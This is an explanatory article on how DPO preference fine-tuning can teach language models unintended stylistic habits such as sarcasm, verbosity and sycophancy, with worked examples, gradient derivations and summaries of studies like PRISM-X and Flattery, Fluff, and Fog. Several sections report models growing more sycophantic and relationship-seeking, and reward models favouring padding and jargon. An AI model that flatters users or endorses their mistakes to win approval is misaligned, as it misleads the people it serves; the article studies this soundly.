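# Sarcasm, tone and writing style as unwanted learned signals in preference fine-tuning

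## Preference pairs, the reference model and unintended differences

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model, after the model has learned to follow instructions. Developers train the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair marked as better, and the training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. The purpose is usually to make the model more helpful, accurate or safe. But the two responses also tend to differ in other ways, such as length, tone or emoji use, and the model can learn those differences along with the intended ones.

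In an invented example, a user asks for the capital of Australia. One response reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra. Maps do exist, you know." The other reads "The capital of Australia is Sydney." A labeller prefers the Canberra response because it is right, which makes it the chosen response and the Sydney one the rejected response. The dataset records the labeller's choice but not the reason for it. A model trained on this pair could learn to name capitals correctly, as intended. It could also learn to attach a snide remark to a factual answer, or to write two sentences where one would do, because the chosen response has those properties too and the rejected response lacks them.

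D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, describe this as a credit assignment problem because paired responses differ in many ways, some unrelated to the preference, and the model has to learn which differences explain the label. One pair with a sneering response would do little harm in a dataset of tens of thousands. But if sneering responses are chosen more often than they are rejected, a model can predict the label from the tone.

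### How a pair gets its label

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe the basic method, in which a model writes two responses to each prompt and human labellers mark the one they prefer. Many later datasets replace the labellers with a machine, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compare several ways of doing so. Developers can ask a language model, called a judge model, to pick the better response. They can also skip the judging and treat the stronger of two models' responses as the chosen one, or have a strong model revise a weaker model's response and treat the revision as the chosen one. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, says its developers paired good responses with deliberately worse ones, on the view that the difference between the two matters more than the quality of either. If that is right, any unintended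 differences between the responses also matter a good deal.

Another common labeller is a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for better. Developers usually train it on human preferences with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a labeller prefers response $y^+$ to $y^-$ for prompt $x$. On the right, $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a reward model scores the Canberra response 2.0 and the Sydney response 0.5. The reward margin, which is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected response's, is 1.5, and the formula predicts that about 82% of labellers would choose Canberra.

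A reward model can label a preference pair correctly without showing which feature decided the result. A margin of 1.5, for example, could come from 2.0 points for being correct minus 0.5 for being rude, or from 1.0 for being correct plus 0.5 for being lively. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on training from human feedback, makes the general point that a reward model compresses many features of a response into one number.

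### The reference model and the DPO loss

In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model toward responses that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips both steps and trains the language model directly on preference pairs. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) call DPO a standard objective for training on a fixed set of preferences.

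DPO works with two copies of the model. One copy changes during training. The other, the reference model, stays exactly as it was before preference fine-tuning began, and normally it is the model that came out of supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model imitates example responses. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

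Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the chosen response and $y^-$ the rejected one. $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives to the whole response $y$ after the prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the reference model's probability for the same response. The logarithms are natural, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, as before. The developers set the positive constant $\beta$, which controls how strongly the training holds the model to the reference. The minus sign in front makes the loss small when the model ranks the pair as the labeller did.

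Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implicit reward, DPO's own score for a response:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

A response's implicit reward is positive if training has made the response more probable than it was under the reference model, negative if less probable, and zero if its probability is unchanged. The loss falls as the chosen response's implicit reward rises relative to the rejected response's.

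At the first step the two copies are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss on any pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, a common setting, and after some training the Canberra response, including the remark, is ten times as probable as before and the Sydney response is a tenth as probable. Their implicit rewards are then about 0.23 and −0.23, a difference of 0.46, and the loss on the pair has dropped to 0.49.

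The loss is calculated from the probability of the whole response, without distinguishing between its parts. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, the words and word fragments that a model writes one at a time, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. "Canberra" contributes one or two terms and the remark about maps contributes several more. An increase in any of these terms lowers the loss.

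The formula for the implicit reward comes out of the older method. There the aim is to maximise the reward minus $\beta$ times a measure of how far the model has moved from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to that problem, in which the best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and divides by a normalising constant $Z(x)$. Solving for the reward gives

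$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, so estimating it takes a great deal of computation. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. As a result, the implicit reward is only useful for ranking responses to the same prompt. If an answer to a geography question has an implicit reward of 0.3 and an answer to a cookery question has 0.1, that is no reason to think the geography answer is better.

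The loss also doesn't specify how the gap between the two responses should widen. The chosen response can become more probable while the rejected one becomes less so, but D'Oosterlinck and colleagues point out that both probabilities can also rise or fall together, as long as the chosen response gains relative to the rejected one. The label records only which response won, not how good either was. In their example, a model whose answers usually deserve 9 out of 10 is trained on pairs in which the chosen responses deserve 8 and the rejected ones 6. Making the chosen responses more probable may then make the model worse. The concern is practical, since they estimate that models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the winning responses in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. If a reference model already gives the capital of Australia correctly and civilly, training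 on the Canberra pair would improve it little and could teach it the sneer.

### Relevant and irrelevant features

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, use the terms "relevant" and "irrelevant" features for the distinction that the Canberra pair relies on. The title is short for "distance-calibrated reward margin", a score for the quality of a pair. Relevant features are the properties that the model should learn from training, such as correctness and helpfulness. Irrelevant features are properties that the task does not target, and their examples include writing style, sarcasm and tone. Huang and Goyal use a fixed list of each.

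Theoretical papers make nearly the same distinction in different terms. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) divides the features of a response into core and spurious ones and assumes that the preference depends only on the core features. Spurious features may still correlate with the preference in the training data, but the correlation may not hold once people use the trained model. In the paper's simplified model, the difference in implicit reward between two responses is a weighted sum of their differences in core and spurious features. Differences in either can therefore lower the loss, and nothing built into DPO favours the core features.

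Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on what the developers want to teach. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization*, a guide for customers who fine-tune its models, lists chat messages with the right tone and style among the best uses of the method. A company that wants its shopping assistant to sound dry and a little rude might use the Canberra pair specifically for its remark about maps. The pair is a problem only if the developers wanted to teach geography, or accuracy in general.

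Huang and Goyal list sarcasm among their irrelevant features and mention a model becoming more sarcastic as an example of the noise that training might pass on, but their text includes no separate figure for sarcasm. The stylistic change they document with direct counts is a growing use of emojis and formatting marks. The Canberra pair therefore illustrates a mechanism, but it isn't evidence of how common sarcasm is in preference data or how readily models pick it up.

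### Noisy differences and mislabelled pairs

Huang and Goyal count a difference between two responses as desired if it concerns a relevant feature and favours the chosen response. They count every other difference as noisy, so a noisy difference can be either in an irrelevant feature, such as the sarcasm, or in a relevant one, where the chosen response is worse on something the training is supposed to improve.

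Suppose the user in the Canberra example had asked for a one-sentence answer. The chosen response has two sentences and the rejected response has one. Following instructions is clearly a relevant feature, and the rejected response does it better. The labeller may still be right to choose Canberra, because a wrong answer is useless even in the requested format. The pair now contains one desired difference, in correctness, and two noisy ones, in sarcasm and instruction-following. A developer who removed all the sarcasm from the data would still be rewarding a response that ignored an instruction.

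Mislabelling is a different fault, in which the label as a whole is wrong, as when somebody marks Sydney as the chosen response. A mislabelled pair will generally contain a difference in a relevant feature that points the wrong way, but a correctly labelled pair can contain one too, as the two-sentence answer shows. Swapping the labels repairs a mislabelled pair, but on the Canberra pair it would remove the reward for sarcasm and also teach the model that the capital is Sydney.

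Cho and colleagues' method treats each label as clean, flipped or tied. It reinforces clean labels, reverses flipped ones and keeps tied ones from pushing the model strongly in either direction. The Canberra pair is clean because the better response won, so the method should reinforce the label, and the model would learn the sneer along with the correct answer. Ties include pairs in which both responses are about equally good or equally bad. Some pairs of equally good responses differ only in irrelevant features, such as "Canberra" with the remark about maps and "Canberra" without it. These pairs matter most for style because the model can learn only a style preference from them, whichever response the labeller marks.

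Rates of disagreement over labels therefore give only a rough idea of how much noise a dataset contains. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran a separate reward model over five open DPO datasets. In four of them, it scored the chosen response higher in only 70–80% of the pairs. Some of the remaining pairs are presumably mislabelled. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that others contain nearly identical responses, for which the choice may have been arbitrary. The reward model may also be wrong about some pairs. Agreement doesn't show that a pair is free of noise either, since a competent reward model would agree with the labeller on the Canberra pair despite the sarcasm.

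### Why the comparison is with the reference model

A sarcastic answer from a model that has been through preference fine-tuning is not, on its own, evidence about the effect of the training, because the model may have been just as sarcastic before. Suppose 30 in 100 answers are sarcastic after training. If the reference model's figure was also 30, the training did not change the overall rate. If it was 2, the rate has risen and the increase needs explaining. If it was 50, the training has reduced the sarcasm. Huang and Goyal therefore compare the trained model's responses with the reference model's responses to the same prompts and ask what has changed.

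*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracks how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model agrees with users in order to please them across successive training stages. The rate more than doubled between the end of supervised fine-tuning and the end of DPO, and it persisted through the reinforcement learning that followed. Testing only the finished model would have revealed the habit but not the stage at which it grew.

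For the reference model in DPO, Rafailov and colleagues recommend the supervised fine-tuned model that wrote the responses, if it is available. Otherwise, they first train a model to imitate the chosen responses in the dataset and use that as the reference. This model may already have learned some of the style of those responses, including any sneering, before DPO begins. Comparing the final model with it would then understate how much of the style came from the preference data, so the comparison should use the model from before both imitation training and DPO.

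## Deciding which stylistic features are unwanted

Comparing the trained model's responses with the reference model's shows how they differ, but not which differences are improvements. For that, developers need a list of the features they meant to teach. Suppose a judge model finds that the trained model's answer to a question is more accurate, shorter and more sarcastic than the reference model's. If the list includes accuracy and brevity but not sarcasm, the desired share, which is the percentage of named differences that are desired, is 67%. If brevity isn't on the list, the desired share is 33%.

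### Huang and Goyal's two lists

Huang and Goyal took their relevant features from ArmoRM, the reward model they also used to calculate reward margins. ArmoRM scores 19 features, which they reduced to 11 by merging duplicates. They then chose 21 irrelevant features by hand, looking for ones that overlapped little with the first 11, and added "other" to catch anything they had missed.

| List | Features |
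|---|---|
| Relevant (11) | helpfulness, correctness, factuality, coherence, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, harmlessness, code complexity, code readability |
| Irrelevant (21, plus "other") | tone, humour, sarcasm, politeness, friendliness, empathy, caring, intimacy, passion, optimism or pessimism, formality, authoritativeness, certainty, explicitness, active or passive, creativity, writing style, type of language, variety of words, repetitiveness, structure |

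Because of this choice, the reward margin and the relevant list cover roughly the same qualities. But "relevant" then means "scored by ArmoRM", which may not match what a particular developer wants to teach. Code readability doesn't matter for a model that answers questions about train times, and it would be strange to call creativity irrelevant for one that writes children's stories.

Several features are hard to classify as relevant or irrelevant. Verbosity is classed as relevant, although it looks like a matter of style, and the judge model is instructed to treat less of it as better. Repetitiveness is classed as irrelevant. A response that makes every point twice is both verbose and repetitive, so if training removes the habit, the drop in verbosity counts as a desired change and the drop in repetitiveness counts as noise. Certainty is classed as irrelevant and honesty as relevant, although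 a response that states a guess as a fact arguably has a fault in both. Structure is classed as irrelevant, but it can determine whether a reader can follow a recipe. Empathy is classed as irrelevant and helpfulness as relevant, but the two are hard to separate when the user is upset.

Some entries on the irrelevant list also overlap. "Tone" appears beside politeness, friendliness, humour and sarcasm, which are all kinds of tone, so a judge model could describe one snide remark in several ways. A difference in an irrelevant feature also counts as noisy regardless of its direction. Training that made a rude reference model civil would lower the desired share as much as training that made a civil one rude. A developer worried about sarcasm in particular would have to count it separately and record whether training increased or reduced it.

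### The same tone under two prompts

Huang and Goyal's example of an irrelevant difference is writing style in answers to factual questions, which is specific to one kind of task. But they apply the same lists of features to every prompt in a general chat dataset, whatever the user wants.

Suppose one user asks for the capital of Australia and another writes, "My mother died on Sunday and I have to speak at the funeral. I don't know where to start." The trained model opens both responses with "I'm so sorry. This must be a very hard week." This opening is absurd in the first response but belongs in the second, where a brisk five-point guide to eulogies would be worse without it. On Huang and Goyal's lists, it is a difference in empathy in both cases and therefore counts as noisy in both. A judge model might avoid this for the second response by labelling the difference "helpfulness" instead,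 but then the measurement depends on which word the judge happened to pick.

People's reasons for choosing a response seem to vary with the subject. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, took 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers, and had GPT-4o suggest why each user preferred the winner. They grouped the 4,469 different reasons it produced and kept the 21 categories that each appeared in at least 1% of the data, which together cover more than 89% of the reasons. Most choices were given two reasons. GPT-4o listed clarity for 48% of choices, thoroughness for 39%, accuracy for 29%, conciseness for 15% and engagement for 11%. Humour and engagement were almost absent for questions about computer science and AI. In the arts and humanities, engagement, originality and humour came up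 more often than average, and accuracy and clarity less often.

Some of these categories don't fit Huang and Goyal's lists well. Clarity, the most common reason, includes good organisation, which they would put under structure and call irrelevant. Thoroughness came up more than twice as often as conciseness. A thorough answer needn't be wordy, but it will usually be longer, so "less verbose is better" is a doubtful rule for chat in general. Thoroughness was most common in questions about politics, farming and food, and conciseness in questions about general knowledge and sport.

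GPT-4o guessed these reasons, though, and it had been instructed to give stylistic ones specifically. Vodrahalli and colleagues checked its guesses by showing 50 people some of the same choices with a menu of possible reasons. These people selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time. But they hadn't made the original choices, so the check shows only that the reasons are plausible.

### When raters like the style

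One objection is that style is part of quality. If people regularly choose the warmer of two equally accurate answers, warmth is part of what they mean by "better", and a developer who calls it noise puts their own taste above the users'. This objection depends partly on whether raters have such tastes.

HH-RLHF, a well-known set of about 169,000 preference pairs from Anthropic, shows little sign of a general preference for any particular tone. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, compared its chosen and rejected responses. Joy was the most common tone in both groups. The chosen responses had slightly more joy and love, and the rejected ones slightly more anger. The correlation between being chosen and positive sentiment was about 0.017, which accounts for about 0.03% of the variation in choices. The correlation with markers of politeness was about −0.007. Oprea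 and Bâra still conclude that tone "plays a meaningful role in preference formation", which seems too strong for numbers this small.

An average over a whole dataset could hide real preferences. If raters like cheerfulness in answers about birthday parties but dislike it in answers about debt, the two effects will cancel out. HH-RLHF also stores each response with the conversation that led to it. Any of that shared text left in the measurement would make the chosen and rejected responses look more alike than they are.

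In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) found clearer evidence of taste by going back to 530 people from 52 countries who had rated model responses two years earlier for the PRISM dataset. Each participant talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which. One was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as Meta released it. The researchers had trained a second with DPO on the pooled PRISM preferences, and a third with a version of DPO that also learns a representation of each user. The fourth was a Llama model with a description of the user in its prompt. Participants held one round of conversations each on a topic of their choice, their values, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing, which PRISM hadn't covered. They spent at least two minutes on each round and then rated every conversation from 0 to 100.

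Participants preferred both fine-tuned models to the plain Llama model, rating the personalised one 5.8 points higher on average and the pooled one 4.3 points higher. The fine-tuned models' first responses were also longer, averaging 355 characters against 306 for the plain model, even though the models that wrote the original PRISM responses had instructions to stay under 50 words. Each extra 100 characters in a first response was associated with 1.57 times the odds that the participant would choose it. Adjusting for length removed much of the pooled model's advantage, but the personalised model kept a clear lead.

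Kirk and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 score the responses from 1 to 10 on four traits. Sycophancy meant excessive agreement, unwarranted flattery and avoiding disagreement. Relationship-seeking meant presenting the model as a friend rather than a tool, for example by claiming shared experiences. Specificity meant concrete content that fitted the user, and opinionatedness meant taking clear positions. The table shows how the fine-tuned models differed from the other two on each trait, and how each trait related to ratings when the other traits and length were held constant.

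| Trait | Change with preference fine-tuning | Rating points per extra point of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | +4.88 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.11 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | no clear relationship |

Multiplying the two columns gives a rough estimate of the rating points associated with each change. The rise in specificity corresponds to about 2.2 points, the rise in sycophancy to about 1.1 and the rise in relationship-seeking to about 0.7. So participants seem to have liked the fine-tuned models partly for their specificity, which most developers would want, and partly for their sycophancy and relationship-seeking, which many wouldn't.

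These are associations, and the causes could run the other way. People who are enjoying a conversation may draw friendlier replies out of a model, and Kirk and colleagues found that more relationship-seeking from the user predicted more of it in the model's next turn. The plain Llama model had also been through Meta's own preference training, so the rises are in addition to any style that training had already taught it.

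Even if participants liked being flattered, a rating at the end of a short conversation is poor evidence that flattery is good for them. Kirk and colleagues cite research that links sycophantic models to less prosocial behaviour in their users, and relationship-seeking models to emotional attachment, but their own experiment didn't measure either effect.

Raters also differ in what they like. Kirk and colleagues mention an analysis by Movva and colleagues (2025) in which Reddit users preferred informal responses and PRISM participants disliked them. A model is a poor substitute for the raters. When GPT-4o played the part of each participant and held its own conversations, it ranked the four models in the right order overall. But it picked the individual participant's favourite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and it valued relationship-seeking less than real people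 did.

### Testing one feature at a time

A longer response in PRISM-X may have won because it was longer or because it said more. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate style from content by rewriting responses. They studied five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 queries. It rewrote each answer to add the feature, for example by making it longer without changing anything else, and then rewrote the result to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites, rather than comparing either with the original answer, so that any quirks GPT-4o introduces when rewriting should appear on both sides.

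Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Four reward models and three general language models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then judged the same pairs. For $N$ pairs, let $m_i$ be 1 if the model prefers the version with the feature in pair $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $h_i$ record the human majority's choice in the same way. The two measures are

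$$\mathrm{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|$$

Skew is how often the model prefers the version with the feature, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with the human majority. A good preference model's skew should be close to the human majority's, which need not be zero or 50%. Similar skew isn't enough, because a model and a human majority could each prefer the flattering version in 50 pairs out of 100 and still disagree about every pair.

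Averaged over the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. The reward models preferred the longer version in 60% of pairs, while people preferred it in 34%. For jargon, the figures were 48% and 21%. The reward models also favored vague answers, and they disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs for both jargon and vagueness.

By contrast, models preferred the more structured version in about 90% of pairs, about as often as people did. In the sycophancy comparisons, people chose the more agreeable version in about half of pairs. The reward models chose it about as often as people did, but the general language models chose it in roughly 75–85% of pairs.

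So people have strong preferences about some features that Huang and Goyal call irrelevant, and reward models are an unreliable guide to those preferences. People mostly rejected padding. This seems to conflict with PRISM-X, but the responses in PRISM-X were very short, and the extra length probably added content.

The reward models' training data may explain part of the gap. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from that data and found that when only one response used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's, so the reward models favoured features that people, on balance, slightly disliked.

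The rewriting doesn't isolate the features perfectly. In the paper's example of a lengthened answer about exercise, the longer version also adds a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and replaces plain words with jargon. The example of a vague answer also adds structure by breaking its points up under labels. The paper prints the same instruction for removing structure as for removing flattery. This is probably a copying error, but it makes the result on structure harder to check.

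Some of the human majorities are also shaky. Bharadwaj and colleagues report 71.9% agreement among raters on length, after leaving out ties and three-way splits. They score a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, so the lowest possible figure is 66.7%, and 71.9% means the raters were unanimous on only about 16% of the remaining pairs. For vagueness, about 57% of the votes were unanimous, but the three raters were the paper's own authors.

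### Writing the list before seeing the results

Huang and Goyal's lists are a reasonable starting point for general chat. For anything narrower, developers should write a list for the task before they look at any of the trained model's outputs. Once they have seen that the model is brief, they can easily decide that brevity was a goal all along. In the example at the start of this section, that decision doubled the desired share. If the list has to change later, developers can report the figure under both versions.

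The list should also separate three judgements that the word "unwanted" combines: whether training targets a feature, whether raters like it, and whether it could do harm. Part of the list for a service that answers factual questions might look like this.

| Feature | Targeted? | Liked by raters? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | No | Unknown | Possibly, if it puts people off asking |
| Numbered lists | No | Yes, in the pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues | No |
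| Warm tone | No | Little sign of it in HH-RLHF | No |
| Sycophancy | No | Partly, in PRISM-X | Yes, when it endorses a mistake |

All four features count as noisy for this model, but they don't all need fixing. The developers could leave the numbered lists alone, or train for them in the next round if users find them useful. The developers should reduce the sycophancy even if raters enjoy it.

For a service that supports bereaved people, warm tone becomes a target, and more of it is better up to a point. The classification of sycophancy doesn't change. Relationship-seeking is the hardest feature to classify, because a judge model could easily misclassify it as warmth, and a grieving user might welcome it at first but come to depend on it over months. Ratings from single conversations can't show whether that dependence develops, so the developers would do better to mark relationship-seeking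 as possibly harmful and count it separately from warmth.

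## How a difference in style becomes a learned habit

A list of wanted and unwanted features helps the developers, but DPO adjusts the model using only the pairs and their labels. The gradient of the DPO loss gives the direction and size of each change to the model's parameters, so we can use it to work out how the model learns a stylistic difference from those pairs.

### The gradient

Let $z$ be the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected response's. The loss on one pair is $-\log \sigma(z)$, and its derivative with respect to $z$ is $\sigma(z) - 1$. The reference model never changes, so its probabilities drop out when we differentiate, which leaves

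$$\nabla_\theta \ell = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\Big]$$

Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so each step raises the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The factor $1-\sigma(z)$ sets the strength of this effect, and it starts at 0.5 because $z$ is initially zero. It approaches 0 for pairs that the model confidently ranks the same way as the labeller, and 1 for pairs that it confidently ranks the opposite way. For the Canberra pair, after the training described earlier, $z$ was 0.46 and the factor was 0.39.

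The factor multiplies the whole bracket. Both responses in the Canberra pair begin with "The capital of Australia is", and the gradients for those words are identical, so they cancel. The remaining gradients come from the words that follow, which are "Canberra" and the sneering remark about maps in one response and "Sydney" in the other. The city name and the remark get the same multiplier, whichever of them determined the label.

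To follow this over a whole dataset, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, use a simplified model called a log-linear policy. Each response has a list of numerical features $\phi(x,y)$, and the probability of a response is proportional to $\exp(\theta^\top\phi(x,y))$, where $\theta$ holds one weight per feature. Write $\Delta\phi$ for the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's, and $\tilde\theta$ for the change in the weights since the reference model. Then $z = \beta\,\tilde\theta^\top\Delta\phi$, and the gradient becomes

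$$\nabla_\theta \ell = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)\,\Delta\phi$$

The gradient changes a feature's weight in proportion to how much that feature differs between the two responses, so a feature that is equal in both gets no update. Moya and colleagues and *Selective Tie Learning* both split the feature difference $\Delta\phi$ into core and spurious features, but the gradient is computed the same way for both kinds.

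### A thousand pairs

An invented dataset of 1,000 preference pairs has two features, correctness and sarcasm. For each pair, a feature scores +1 if the chosen response has more of it than the rejected one, −1 if it has less and 0 if the two are equal.

| Feature | Chosen has more | Equal | Chosen has less | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 600 | 200 | 200 | 0.4 |
| Sarcasm | 300 | 500 | 200 | 0.1 |

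At the first step the factor $1-\sigma(z)$ is 0.5 for every pair, so the average gradient is $-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\mu$, where $\mu$ is the list of mean differences. The step raises the weights on correctness and sarcasm in the proportion 0.4 to 0.1, so sarcasm gets a quarter of the weight that correctness gets. This starts the habit, even though half of the pairs contain no difference in sarcasm and the sarcastic response wins only 60% of the time in the other half.

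### Where the weights settle

The first step doesn't determine the last one. As the weights grow, the factor $1-\sigma(z)$ changes from pair to pair, and training can strengthen an early habit or undo it. While $z$ is small, the factor is roughly $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{z}{4}$. Putting this into the average gradient gives

$$\nabla_\theta L \approx -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma\,\tilde\theta, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top\big]$$

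and the weights stop moving when this is zero, at

$$\tilde\theta^\star = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

$\Sigma$ is the second-moment matrix of the feature differences. With two features, it has three distinct entries. The average squared difference in correctness, $\Sigma_{cc}$, is 0.8, because the responses differ in correctness in 800 of the 1,000 pairs. The average squared difference in sarcasm, $\Sigma_{ss}$, is 0.5. The third entry, the cross-moment $\Sigma_{cs}$, is the average product of the two differences. It is positive if the more correct response in a pair also tends to be the more sarcastic one, and negative if it tends to be the less sarcastic one. The table of 1,000 pairs doesn't determine this entry, because it gives the counts for each feature separately.

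For two features, the weight on sarcasm works out as

$$\tilde\theta_s^\star = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss}-\Sigma_{cs}^2}$$

Moya and colleagues find that a spurious feature can gain weight in two ways, which correspond to the two terms in the numerator. One term is the mean difference in the feature itself, $\mu_s$. The other depends on the feature's cross-moment with the core feature, so they call it correlation leakage. The next table gives the fitted weights for four possible cross-moments, in multiples of $2/\beta$. Every row has the same counts for each feature, and therefore the same first gradient step.

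| Cross-moment | Weight on correctness | Weight on sarcasm |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | −0.13 |

With a cross-moment of zero, the weight on sarcasm ends up at two-fifths of the weight on correctness, up from a quarter after the first step. The ratio rises because the first step depends on how many pairs favour a feature overall, while the fitted weight depends on how often the feature is preferred in pairs whose responses differ on it, which is 60% for sarcasm and 75% for correctness.

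### Which way leakage runs

If the more correct response is usually preferred and sarcastic responses tend to be more correct, leakage lowers the weight on sarcasm, because the leakage term in the formula has a minus sign. The word "leakage" suggests the opposite, that sarcasm gains weight from correctness when the two go together. Moya and colleagues describe it as weight meant for core features leaking into spurious ones, and *Selective Tie Learning* similarly describes spurious features as inheriting the predictive signal of core ones.

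The reason is easiest to see when the mean difference in sarcasm is zero, so that sarcastic responses win as often as they lose. If the cross-moment is 0.2 and the other numbers stay the same, the sarcastic responses are usually the more correct ones and should win more than half the time. Because they win only half the time, the fit gives sarcasm a negative weight, −0.22 in multiples of $2/\beta$. If the cross-moment is −0.2, the sarcastic responses are usually less correct but still win half the time, so sarcasm gets a positive weight of 0.22.

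So a developer can't rule out a sarcastic habit by checking that sarcastic responses are chosen as often as they are rejected. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) applies the same framework, with factual content as the core feature and style as the spurious one. It acknowledges that cancelling the mean difference in style does not remove the leakage.

### When the habit fades during training

In the row with a cross-moment of 0.2, the fitted weight on sarcasm is zero, although the first step raises it. These counts produce that row:

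| | Chosen more sarcastic | Equally sarcastic | Chosen less sarcastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen more correct | 225 | 300 | 75 |
| Equally correct | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Chosen less correct | 25 | 100 | 75 |

When two responses in this dataset are equally correct, the more sarcastic one wins half the time. When one is more correct, it wins three times out of four, whether or not it is also more sarcastic. Sarcasm therefore has no influence on the labels. The more sarcastic response wins more often than it loses only because it is more often the more correct one.

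At first DPO raises the weights on both correctness and sarcasm. As the weight on correctness grows, the factor $1-\sigma(z)$ falls towards 0.25 for the 600 pairs in which the more correct response won, and rises towards 0.75 for the 200 in which it lost. The pairs where the chosen response is more sarcastic outnumber those where the rejected one is by 150 among the 600, but fall short by 50 among the 200. Multiplying these differences by the factors gives 37.5 in each direction, so the updates to the sarcasm weight cancel and it settles at zero. This holds for the exact DPO loss as well as the approximation. A training run that stops early would still keep some weight on sarcasm.

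Moya and colleagues prove that spurious features "generically" get a nonzero weight, meaning for all but a vanishingly small set of possible values of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. Exact cancellation is therefore rare if $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ can be anything, but labelling ties them together. If labellers follow the Bradley-Terry formula and respond only to core features, and the model can use those same features, then the cancellation is exact and the exact optimum puts no weight on the spurious features, however strongly they correlate with the core ones.

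One of the paper's simulations seems to support this. The researchers generated 10,000 pairs in which core and spurious features were correlated but the simulated labeller used only the core features. They then trained a log-linear model on these pairs for 15,000 steps. The spurious weights rose past the formula's prediction, then drifted down but still finished above it. Moya and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to margins too large for the approximation, but cancellation would also produce a rise followed by a decline.

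A lasting habit therefore requires more than a correlation between style and label. Labellers may respond to the style itself. The log-linear analysis assumes that they don't, but Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiments with rewritten answers found strong preferences about length and structure, so the assumption is doubtful for some features. The model may also be worse than the labellers at judging the relevant feature. Suppose doctors label answers to hard medical questions, and the correct answers mostly come from a source with a snide manner. A model that can't tell which answer is correct can still detect the snideness, and because this is the best available clue to the label, nothing in training pushes the model to stop using it.

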